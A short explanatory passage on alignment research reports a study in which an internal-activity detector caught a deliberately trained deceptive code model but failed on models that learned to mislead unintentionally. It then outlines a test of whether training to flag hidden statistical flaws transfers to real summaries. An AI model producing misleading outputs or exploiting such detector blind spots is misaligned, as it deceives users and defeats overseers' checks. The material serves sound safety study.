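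Wen and colleagues tried to catch misleading outputs with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. On a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, this kind of detector scored 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%. It did little better than guessing on models that had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it. Success at detecting deliberately trained behavior is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch behavior that arises unintentionally.

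A developer can test transfer on tasks that are hard for ordinary raters but not for experts. For the tutoring summaries, the developer could invent several thousand trial reports in which a few schools account for the whole gain, and train the policy to point this out. A program can check the answers because the developer knows which schools account for the gain. The statistician would then check the policy's summaries of 100 real papers, comparing those it wrote before training with those it wrote after.

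If the share of summaries that explain where the gain came from rises from 30% to 60%, the skill has transferred to real papers. The statistician should also look for flaws that the training didn't cover, such as failing to mention that many pupils dropped out of the trial. If those are as common as before, the policy has learned to report one particular problem rather than to look for whatever might mislead a school board.
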